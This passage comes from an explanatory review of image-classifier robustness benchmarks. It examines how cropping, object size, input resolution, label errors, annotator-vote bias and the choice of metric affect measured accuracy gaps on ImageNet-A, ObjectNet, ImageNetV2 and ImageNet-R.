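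Taesiri and colleagues also tried random zooms in MEMO, a method that briefly retrains the network on altered copies of each test image to make its answers for the copies agree. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.13% to 77.50% on ImageNet and from 35.92% to 38.85% on ObjectNet. This narrowed the gap between the two datasets by about 1.6 points, roughly a tenth of the reduction seen with the best of 36 crops.

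### The middle of the picture

Zooming into the centre of every image by a fixed amount uses the labels only to choose that amount. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging the images and taking the centre crop.

ImageNet-A's filter probably contributes to this. If the filter used only crops at the usual scale, the network whose errors determined the selection may classify some of those images correctly at a new scale. But the filter can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe gains nearly as much as the older ResNet-50. The newer one scores 16.62% on ImageNet-A with the standard crop and 29.65% with its most confident zoomed-in crop, a gain of 13.0 points, while the older one gains 15.9 points by the same method.

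To locate the useful parts of the images, Taesiri and colleagues computed upper-bound accuracy for each of the nine positions. The centre did best on every dataset. For ResNet-50, it beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but by only 1 to 5 points on the other datasets. The researchers call this a severe centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) used ImageNet's bounding boxes to measure the position and size of its objects. Most are near the middle of the image, and on average they fill about half of it. An off-centre crop of an ImageNet image therefore usually contains part of the object, whereas an off-centre crop of a small mug on a kitchen floor may contain only floor. This makes the nine-position test sensitive to object size as well as position, and much of the difference between the datasets may come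 from size.

Taesiri and colleagues tested centre zoom at 11 scales on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, with the shorter side ranging from 128 to 448 pixels. The ImageNet-trained networks improved as the scale rose, but CLIP did best at the standard 256 pixels and got worse in both directions. They think CLIP finds the relevant region without zooming. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that CLIP's training included few tightly cropped objects.

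However, centre-cropping does lower CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A. Using the model's most confident answer from ten ordinary crops, which together cover more of the picture, raises accuracy from 71.28% to 78.25%. The same change adds only half a percentage point on ObjectNet.

CLIP models are also biased towards the centre of the image. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) compares their accuracy on central and off-centre objects in What'sUp, a small set of photographs with objects in controlled positions. In one version of the comparison, the large CLIP model scored 94.2% on central objects and 80.4% on off-centre ones, and a smaller model scored 62.9% and 32.9%. Test sets with centred objects may therefore overstate these models' accuracy.

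### Cropping ImageNet-A by hand

Zooming in makes the object larger and also removes some of its surroundings. Borji had suspected that ObjectNet's surroundings are more cluttered than ImageNet's, but had not measured this. Taesiri and colleagues tested both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet with a detector that recognises 1,203 kinds of object, and found more objects per image in each than in ImageNet. The difference was very clear for ImageNet-A. For ObjectNet it was barely significant at the 5% level, which suggests a small difference, since the comparison used thousands of images from each dataset.

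Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, tried to separate the effects of size and background. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the labelled objects in ImageNet-A. They discarded 127 images that they could not recognise or that showed objects from several classes, such as a lynx among chairs, leaving 7,373 crops.

Li and colleagues also tested using a detector to find the regions instead of hand-drawn boxes. The table compares the two approaches.

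| Network | Original images | Regions from a detector | Hand-drawn crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that adds deliberately altered images to the training set. Li and colleagues gave the two EfficientNets the original images at 600 by 600 pixels and the crops at 400 by 400, so that cropping would enlarge the objects less. Cropping still raised accuracy by 11 to 15 points.

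The detector provided more than 60% of that gain without anyone marking the object. For the EfficientNets, it proposed 20 regions per image, and the unchanged classifier labelled each one. The comparison is less direct for the other two networks, because Li and colleagues retrained them as detectors on only the 200 ImageNet-A classes.

They examined object size more closely with ResNet-50. They sorted the crops into five groups by size and gave each group a matching input size, so that the objects stayed about as large as in the full image. Accuracy was 16.94%, and it rose to 25.17% when they enlarged every crop to the usual 224 pixels. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to removing the background and the other 8 to enlarging the object.

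The first figure is probably too high. In 2,140 of the images, the object already spanned more than half of the picture, so cropping changed relatively little, yet ResNet-50's accuracy on these images still rose from 0% to 11.92%. The filter had kept only images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any change of framing would have led it to classify some of them correctly. Results from networks that the filter did not use are better evidence that background matters.

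Enlarging the input helps much more with the smallest objects than with the largest. When Li and colleagues doubled the input size, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 7.60% to 27.53% on a group of 868 crops in which the object spanned between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture. For the group with the largest objects, doubling added 2 points.

Good framing did not bring the networks up to human accuracy. Li and colleagues made a further set of 3,286 images, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object takes up about as much of the picture as it does in ImageNet. Two trained people classified 600 of these images and got 79.5% and 76.7% right. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.57% on the full set. The researchers had again removed every crop that a ResNet-50 recognised, which makes the test unfair to networks with similar weaknesses, although people can still recognise most of the images.

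### Varying size, position and background

*Corner Cases* tests these factors on the same objects. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet images and filled the holes with an image-editing model. They then pasted each object at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, onto its own filled-in background or one from another image. The table gives accuracy for ConvNeXt-Base, which scores 85.86% on ordinary ImageNet images.

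| Object size in a 224-pixel image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 79.82% | 76.54% | 67.43% | 60.92% |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 74.42% | 70.05% | 50.81% | 46.47% |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 59.62% | 50.14% | 20.15% | 14.98% |

Moving the object to the corner lowers accuracy by 3 to 10 points. Shrinking it from 112 to 56 pixels lowers accuracy by 20 to 26 points on its own background and by 46 to 47 points on another. Small object size therefore reduces accuracy much more when the background suggests a different class, as it may in an ObjectNet photograph of a hammer on a bed.

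The images are artificial, and squeezing every object into a square distorts its shape. Some of the filled-in backgrounds also contain objects, so a few "errors" may be reasonable answers. ObjectNet's gap can't be inferred from this table, but the table makes size a more plausible cause than position.

Networks can learn to handle small objects. A standard ResNet-50 scored 6.78% on the smallest objects placed in the corner of another image's background. After Fatima and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations, it scored 54.45%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet's large, centred objects rather than from the network's design.

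Djolonga and colleagues found that pretraining on more images also makes a network's accuracy less dependent on an object's size, position and rotation. They pasted 614 objects onto 867 plain backgrounds and varied these three properties. The extra data improved accuracy most on objects that covered 10% to 20% of the picture.

### Larger inputs

Enlarging the whole input avoids having to guess where the object is. Djolonga and colleagues tested each network at eight input sizes, from 64 to 768 pixels. Choosing the best size substantially raised most networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They then applied FixRes, which fine-tunes a network on ImageNet's training images with the cropping used at test time. This barely helped on ImageNet but often brought further large gains on the other two datasets.

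ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. Its images are only 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them adds no information, and the best test size was often the one used in training. The benefit on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet therefore probably comes at least partly from detail that the standard resizing removes.

More recent models show the same pattern. *ABC* (2025) describes a model built on Qwen2-VL-7B, a multimodal language model that accepts images of different sizes. When the researchers increased the resolution at test time, without further training, the ABC model's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 12% to 47.5%. Its ObjectNet accuracy rose by 23.4%, presumably in percentage points, while its ImageNet accuracy improved much less. ObjectNet's images have 13 times as many pixels as ImageNet's on average, so there is more detail to recover.

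*Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that, like CLIP, match images to text, at up to four input sizes. The table shows four of the models.

| Model and input size | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma 2, 336 pixels | 66.3% | 45.0% | 85.3% | 64.0% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2, 1,036 pixels | 73.2% | 73.2% | 90.9% | 74.9% |
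| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, 336 pixels | 74.5% | 76.9% | 91.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, 1,036 pixels | 75.0% | 85.1% | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| C-RADIOv4-So400m, 336 pixels | 80.9% | 80.4% | 94.3% | 78.9% |
| C-RADIOv4-So400m, 1,036 pixels | 81.9% | 87.9% | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2-H, 672 pixels | 75.7% | 64.7% | 82.0% | 67.6% |
| MetaCLIP 2-H, 1,036 pixels | 64.8% | 41.7% | 64.4% | 52.2% |

With the same weights, EmbeddingGemma 2 has a 21-point gap between ImageNet and ImageNet-A at 336 pixels and no gap at 1,036 pixels. A class-matched baseline would probably still show a gap at the larger size, but differences in class lists cannot explain why the gap changes with image size.

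The first three models gain much more from larger inputs on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. They also gain more on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, though the difference is small for C-RADIOv4. They gain less on ImageNet-R than on ObjectNet, which would make sense if ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures tend to fill the frame. MetaCLIP 2-H gets worse on all four sets at 1,036 pixels, and its ImageNet-A gap grows from 11 to 23 points. Testing every model at the same large size would therefore make MetaCLIP 2-H look fragile for a reason that has little to do with unusual photographs.

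### Better framing or better recognition?

Some progress on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet seems to come from better framing. Taesiri and colleagues point out that an ordinary ViT-B/32 reaches 24.69% on ImageNet-A with its most confident zoomed-in crop, up from 9.64%. That is about the same as the 24.1% reported for Robust ViT, a transformer trained for robustness. A higher score from a new training method may therefore mean that the network has become better at picking out small objects rather than at handling odd shapes or poses.

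Framing explains only part of the difference between models. With the best of 36 crops, ResNet-50 and CLIP have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 94.46% and 94.19%. On ObjectNet, CLIP still leads by 20 points, compared with 30 under the standard crop. Both models had the same number of tries and the same classes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the remaining lead.

Whether a failure caused by framing counts as a lack of robustness depends on how the model is used. A phone app that shrinks every photograph to 224 pixels will miss small objects, and its users won't care which step lost the detail. But if the developer can fix the problem by changing one setting, the low score is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

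Evaluators should choose the input size before the test. Djolonga and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best size for each shifted test set shows only what is possible, because in practice there are no labelled images from the new setting to guide the choice. Tomasini and colleagues' main results use the best size and the best of three cropping methods for each dataset. This is far milder than choosing a crop for each image, but it can still change the sign of a gap. PE-Core-L, another model they compare, scores 81.9% on ImageNet and 79.9% on ObjectNet at 672 pixels. With the best size for each dataset, it scores 83.5% on ImageNet and 84.5% on ObjectNet.

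## Errors in labels and in annotators' votes

A correct answer can count as an error because the image's label is incomplete, as with the hammer on the bed, or wrong, as when a photograph of a suspension bridge is labeled "pier".

Bad labels can also reward wrong answers. Let *U* be the share of images on which the evaluator marks a correct answer wrong, minus the share on which the evaluator marks a wrong answer right. Then

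$$\text{gap}_{\text{measured}} = \text{gap}_{\text{true}} + (U_{\text{shift}} - U_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose a classifier correctly recognises 90% of the clean images and 70% of the shifted ones. If bad labels lower its measured accuracy by 5 points on both sets, it scores 85% and 65%, and the gap is still 20 points. If they lower it by 5 points on the shifted set alone, the gap grows to 25 points, and if they do so on the clean set alone, the gap shrinks to 15.

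### ImageNet's own labels

When Volkov and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set to create ReImageNet, they found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. This figure consists of the 8.3% of images where a different ImageNet class fits and the 3.8% that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of all images have several valid labels. The original label is one of them in over 90% of these cases, so it is incomplete rather than wrong.

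Some corrections required research. Volkov and colleagues traced a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to "sidewinder", a species that looks almost the same. Other corrections depend on judgement, because the team rewrote class definitions that did not fit the images. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier check by online workers that put the error rate at 5.83%, about half of Volkov and colleagues' estimate.

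The new labels raise some models' measured accuracy much more than others'. On the images that show at least one ImageNet class, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a multimodal language model from OpenAI, rises from 72.5% to 77.6%. The accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, rises only from 91.33% to 91.38%.

EVA-02 gains so little from the new labels partly because it repeats ImageNet's labelling errors. For 4,150 images, the original label is wrong but another class fits. EVA-02 gives a valid answer for about 1,400 of these, and the published accuracies imply that it gives the wrong original label for at least 1,370. The new labels raise its accuracy on the first group and lower it on the second. A network can learn these errors from the training images, whose labels came from a similar process. Repeating them would probably help it less on a shift set that other people labelled,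 so some of EVA-02's clean accuracy may not reflect recognition.

An evaluator who corrects only the clean labels would widen GPT-5.4's gap by about 5 points and leave EVA-02's almost unchanged.

### Estimating the errors in the shift sets

Nobody has relabelled ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet as thoroughly. Volkov and colleagues instead estimated label errors in these datasets from the answers of two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, chosen because they tend to make different mistakes. If both models give the same answer and it differs from the label, there is reason to suspect the label is wrong.

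For ImageNet-A, the estimate works as follows:

1. Take the ImageNet validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes and keep those on which the two models agree.
2. Compare the shared answers with the corrected ReImageNet labels. The models are wrong on 2.57% of these images.
3. Find the ImageNet-A images on which the models agree. There are 3,541 of them.
4. Compare those answers with ImageNet-A's own labels. They conflict on 14.80% of the images, or about 524.
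5. Subtract the first error rate from the second and multiply by the number of images. The result is 12.23% of 3,541, or 433 images.

The subtraction accounts for cases where both models make the same mistake. The table shows the results for four test sets, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Test set | All images | Images on which the models agree | Error rate on matching ImageNet classes | Error rate on test set | Estimated mislabelled images | Share of all images |
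|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |

These shares are small next to the gaps of older networks. Even if a ResNet-50 had answered all 433 ImageNet-A images correctly, fixing their labels would close only 5.8 points of its roughly 88-point gap. Fixing labels could close at most 1.5 of 56 points on ImageNet-R, and at most 2.3 of 40 to 45 points for the networks in the original ObjectNet study.

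Label errors matter much more for models that make few mistakes. C-RADIOv4, one of the image-text models tested at several input sizes, reached 87.9% on ImageNet-A, 95.0% on ImageNet-R and 81.6% on ObjectNet at its larger size. If it identifies the mislabelled images correctly, those answers are marked wrong and make up nearly half of its errors on ImageNet-A, three tenths on ImageNet-R and an eighth on ObjectNet. Label errors alone could therefore produce a difference of one or two points between two such models.

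### Is the estimate really a minimum?

Volkov and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the figures include only images on which the two models agree, and some of the other images must have bad labels too. But the figures are lower bounds only if the models behave the same way on the shift set as on ImageNet, and in particular agree on a wrong answer at the same rate.

That is hard to believe for ImageNet-A, whose makers selected its images because they fooled a classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues found that quite different networks share weaknesses on these images, so GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g may well share some too. If *q* is the true rate of shared mistakes on the 3,541 images, the estimate becomes

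$$(14.80\% - q) \times 3{,}541$$

Volkov and colleagues set *q* at 2.57%. If *q* were 8%, about 241 images would have bad labels rather than 433. People could determine how many labels are bad by looking at the 524 disputed images, which is a small job compared with relabelling ImageNet.

There is also reason to expect many label errors in ImageNet-A, because its filter kept images whose labels disagreed with a ResNet-50's prediction, including mislabelled images that the model classified correctly. If 1% of the 81,413 downloaded dragonfly images had been mislabelled and the filter had kept all of those, they would have made up 9% of the 8,925 images left. Hendrycks and colleagues then selected images by hand, which should have removed many of the mislabelled ones.

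The two error rates also use different scoring rules. In ReImageNet, any valid label counts as correct, but in the shift sets, only the label assigned to the image does. If both models name the quilt under an ObjectNet hammer, that counts as an error, whereas naming a quilt in an ImageNet photograph does not. The ObjectNet figure therefore probably includes incomplete labels as well as wrong ones. Both lower a model's score, but most people would count only wrong labels as mislabelling.

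The same difference undermines the paper's claim that label errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in the derived test sets as in ImageNet. Those ratios compare the derived sets' uncorrected labels with ImageNet's corrected ones, so they do not show that the derived sets have worse labels than the original ImageNet, where about 12% of labels are wrong.

ImageNet-A's classes seem to overlap less than ImageNet's. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models by likely cause. Overlapping class definitions explained up to 8.5% of a model's errors on ImageNet but less than 0.8% on ImageNet-A, whose makers had chosen classes to avoid such overlap. Missing labels for other objects in the image explained up to 60% of errors on ImageNet. Peychev and colleagues did not check for missing labels on ImageNet-A because its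 makers had aimed for one object per image, so they could not have found any images that contained more.

Even for the best models, their program left at least half of the ImageNet-A errors unexplained and classed them as severe failures. On ImageNet, it explained up to 95% of errors. Most mistakes on ImageNet-A therefore do not look like technicalities, although the unexplained errors could also include some caused by plainly wrong labels.

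### Labels in ObjectNet

Borji found several kinds of label problem while drawing boxes on ObjectNet's images. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, he points to a pillow, a skirt and a tray whose labels he considers wrong. Some objects, such as a container of pet food, can be identified only by reading the text on them. He did not count these cases, so his examples cannot confirm or refute the estimate of 436 images.

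He also lists groups of classes that are easy to confuse:

- bath towel, bed sheet, full-sized towel, and dishrag or hand towel
- T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt
- ruler, spatula, pen and match
- padlock and combination lock
- envelope and letter

The problem differs between groups. A padlock that opens with a combination belongs to two classes, so either answer is right. A folded bath towel may be impossible to tell from a hand towel in a photograph that gives no sense of scale. A model that confuses a ruler with a spatula has made a mistake, even if the camera angle makes it understandable. Accepting every answer within a group would count the model as correct in all three cases.

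### Why five guesses are a weak remedy

Top-5 accuracy is the usual way to allow for images with several objects, but it can be both too strict and too lenient. For example, a photograph of an office may contain a desk, laptop, keyboard, space bar, screen and mouse, all ImageNet classes. A classifier could name five of these correctly and still be marked wrong because the label is the sixth.

Top-5 accuracy is too lenient when the classes are similar. ImageNet has five classes of turtle and terrapin, so a classifier that can recognise a turtle but cannot tell the species apart can list all five and be scored as correct. Five guesses also help more when there are fewer classes. Five random guesses include the right class 0.5% of the time with 1,000 classes and 4.4% of the time with ObjectNet's 113.

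In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) used multi-label accuracy, which counts a classifier's single guess as correct if it matches any class that is valid for the image. To find the valid classes, they collected the first guesses of 72 models on 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Three of the researchers then spent three months judging all 182,597 distinct guesses.

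They accepted an answer if it named another object in the picture, if it was a synonym or a broader class, or if the picture was ambiguous. For instance, an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", and a shore could be a lakeshore or a seashore if the far side of the water is not visible. In one image labelled "picket fence", a wedding party stands in front of the fence, so "groom" and "gown" also count.

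Top-1 accuracy underestimated multi-label accuracy by a median of 8.9 points, and top-5 accuracy overestimated it by a median of 7.4 points. All three measures ranked the models in nearly the same order.

Multi-label scoring also has weaknesses. Borji notes that a model can score well by naming objects in the picture even if it confuses their locations. The lists of valid answers also go out of date, because Shankar and colleagues judged only classes that some model had predicted. Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a stronger model's 676 apparent mistakes on ImageNet and found that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. After this review, the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. They also judged about 40% of the remaining mistakes to be obvious errors that a person would not make.

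They then sampled 100 of the model's unreviewed errors on ImageNetV2 and rejected 47 for the same reasons, close to the 44% rejected on ImageNet. Removing equal shares of errors still narrows the gap. If a model makes errors on 4% of clean images and 8% of shifted ones, and half of each are due to the labels, the gap falls from 4 points to 2. Nobody can yet make this correction on ObjectNet because it lacks multi-label annotations.

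### How people score on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Shankar and colleagues also measured how well people do under multi-label scoring. Five of the researchers trained on ImageNet's classes, wrote a guide to the difficult ones, and labelled a mixed set of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image. The table compares the five researchers with three networks. FixRes is a large ResNeXt trained on a billion Instagram images. The gaps are as published and can differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded accuracies.

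| Network or person | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 points |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 points |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 points |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 points |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 points |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 points |

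All the tested models lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while no person lost a full point. This supports the premise that an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both sets. The clearest example is Person A, who was less accurate than FixRes on ImageNet but more accurate on ImageNetV2.

With 1,000 images per set, each accuracy is uncertain by about plus or minus two points, so the people's true gaps may not be exactly zero. A, B and C had reviewed the same images for the multi-label annotations, though they then did not look at them for six months. D and E had never seen the images, and their gaps are just as small. All five had trained hard for the task, so the result may not hold for people in general.

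### How noisy votes lowered accuracy on ImageNetV2

The drop on ImageNetV2 was larger under ordinary top-1 scoring, where Recht and colleagues found that models lost 11 to 14 points. Noise in the annotators' votes caused part of that drop.

ImageNet's makers had kept only the candidate images that enough online workers accepted. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for classifiers, so Recht and colleagues tried to give the new test set the same mix of selection frequencies as the old one. They measured the selection frequencies of some ImageNet images and of many new candidates from Flickr, using about ten workers per image. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range.

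In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in this method and explained it with coins. Pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. To match pile A, somebody flips every coin ten times and picks the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, so another ten flips would give about five heads each.

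The Flickr candidates resemble pile B. Most had not passed any filter, so an unclear image that got eight votes out of ten probably got some of them by chance. An ImageNet image with eight votes had already passed one round of checks, so it was more likely to be clear enough to average nine. Matching Flickr images to ImageNet images by votes therefore gave ImageNetV2 images that were, on average, less clear than ImageNet's. Random noise in the votes is enough to cause this, even if annotators favour neither dataset.

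Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified model. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency and *n* the number of workers who vote on it. If *s* follows a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1) with parameters α and β for Flickr, and α + 1 and β for ImageNet, the matched dataset is a mixture:

$$p_{\text{V2}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

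With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the result is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like unfiltered Flickr. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but no number of workers brings it to zero.

To test this on the real datasets, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image from ImageNet and ImageNetV2 samples to 40 new workers, without saying which dataset it came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the original votes, ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead, at 73% to 71%. The new workers were screened more carefully, which may explain why both figures rose, but the original data also show signs of the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

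They then estimated how models would have scored if the match had worked. The simplest way is to take a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images at each selection frequency and weight it by how common that frequency is in ImageNet:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \text{acc}_{\text{V2}}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) p_{\text{ImageNet}}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)$$

With 40 votes per image, this cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so a weaker form of the same bias remains. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one vote at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modelling the true selection frequencies and the noise directly reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By that estimate, the failed match caused about 8 of the original 11.7 points.

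The last figure depends on the curves that Engstrom and colleagues fitted, though the result changed little when they varied the number of parameters. They also left out some sources of bias, such as the tendency of some workers to accept more images than others regardless of what the images show. Allowing for this might shrink the drop further.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to images with more than one valid label being more common there than in ImageNet. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 48% of ImageNetV2's images have more than one valid label. This effect may overlap with the voting bias, because workers may be less likely to accept an image in which the labelled object is one of many, so the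 two corrections can't simply be added together.

The human results limit how far either explanation can excuse the models' drop in accuracy. If ImageNetV2's images are less clear, one might expect people to do worse on them too, yet Shankar and colleagues' five labellers did about equally well on both sets. The failed match can explain why the new images were harder for models than Recht and colleagues had intended, but a classifier as robust as those five people would have lost little accuracy on them.

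## Turning two accuracies into a robustness score

Shankar and colleagues' five human labellers lost so little accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 that they would count as robust by almost any measure. Classifiers usually lose more, and their clean accuracies differ, so a comparison between two of them depends on how the evaluator combines each one's accuracy on the clean and shifted test sets. Researchers commonly use four measures, which can rank the same classifiers differently.

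### Four measures

The simplest measure is accuracy on the shift set alone. The accuracy gap subtracts that from clean accuracy, and the ratio divides it by clean accuracy:

$$\text{ratio}(f) = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)}$$

The loss that Zimmerli and colleagues calculate for ImageNet-R is one minus this ratio.

Taori and colleagues introduced the fourth measure, effective robustness. It compares a model's shifted accuracy with what ordinary models of the same clean accuracy achieve:

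$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the baseline, which predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. To find it, Taori and colleagues plot many standard models and fit a straight line after rescaling both accuracies:

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The slope *w* and intercept *b* come from the fit. Here, "logit" means a rescaled accuracy, not a classifier's raw score for a class. The rescaling stretches both ends of the range, so the step from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as long as the one from 50% to 60%. Taori and colleagues chose this rescaling because it gave the best straight-line fits.

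They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, and model B scores 90% and 76%. The last column of the table uses an invented baseline with *w* = 1 and *b* = −0.6, which predicts shifted accuracies of 68.7% for A and 83.2% for B.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap | Ratio | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
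| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 93.8% | +6.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 84.4% | −7.2 points |

B is the better choice for anyone who only needs to classify the shifted images, because it gets slightly more of them right. Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. B's effective robustness would be higher only if ordinary models gained less than one point on the shift set as their clean accuracy rose from 80% to 90%.

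The gap and the ratio also imply a baseline for how shifted accuracy changes with clean accuracy. Two models have the same gap if one is ahead of the other by equal amounts on both test sets, and the same ratio if their shifted accuracies are in proportion to their clean ones. Real models may not follow either pattern, which is the reason to fit a line. If two models have the same clean accuracy, though, all four measures rank them the same way.

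A training technique can raise effective robustness while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when a technique is added to a model. They consider a technique useful only if effective and relative robustness are both positive.

### Training methods on ImageNet-R

In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report clean and shifted error for a ResNet-50, eight variations on it and the larger ResNet-152. One variation is pretrained on the full ImageNet. Another, CBAM, adds self-attention, which helps a network relate distant parts of an image. Speckle noise, style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training images. Style transfer redraws them in the style of artworks, AugMix combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment passes each image through another network whose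 internal workings have been deliberately distorted.

The table converts their errors into accuracies and adds the ratio. It also gives a rough estimate of effective robustness, calculated from a line through the plain ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

| Network | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Gap | Ratio | Rough effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points | 39.2% | 0 |
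| + full-ImageNet pretraining | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 points | 40.0% | −3.1 points |
| + CBAM | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 points | 39.6% | −3.5 points |
| + adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points | 41.9% | +23.2 points |
| + speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 54.0 points | 41.2% | +2.6 points |
| + style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 points | 45.6% | +9.4 points |
| + AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 points | 44.2% | +1.3 points |
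| + DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 points | 45.6% | +4.3 points |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 points | 50.9% | +11.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 points | 44.3% | 0 |

Adversarial training has the smallest gap, at 43.5 points, but also the highest error on ImageNet-R, at 68.6%. The gap shrinks because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17.2 points and shifted accuracy by only 4.7. A researcher could call it the best method here by reporting the gap or effective robustness, or the worst by reporting shifted accuracy. By the ratio, it ranks sixth out of ten.

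The ranking of style transfer and DeepAugment also depends on the metric. Style transfer has the smaller gap (49.6 points against 50.3), while DeepAugment has the lower error (57.8% against 58.5%). Their ratios differ by less than a tenth of a point, in DeepAugment's favour, but style transfer is about five points ahead on rough effective robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues call DeepAugment the best standalone technique based on its error rate.

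Self-attention (CBAM) raises clean accuracy by 0.9 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.7, so it widens the gap, though only by 0.2 points. Judged by ImageNet-R accuracy or by the ratio of the two accuracies, it helps slightly.

The last column depends on two networks whose clean accuracies are 1.1 points apart, so small errors in those accuracies could change it considerably, especially for adversarial training, whose clean accuracy is far from both. For DeepAugment combined with AugMix, the column is close to a more careful estimate by Taori and colleagues, who fitted a line to many more models and found an effective robustness of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained that way.

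That combination beats the plain ResNet-50 on every measure and has almost the same clean accuracy, so the claim that it helps on ImageNet-R does not depend on which measure is used.

### The testbed of 204 models

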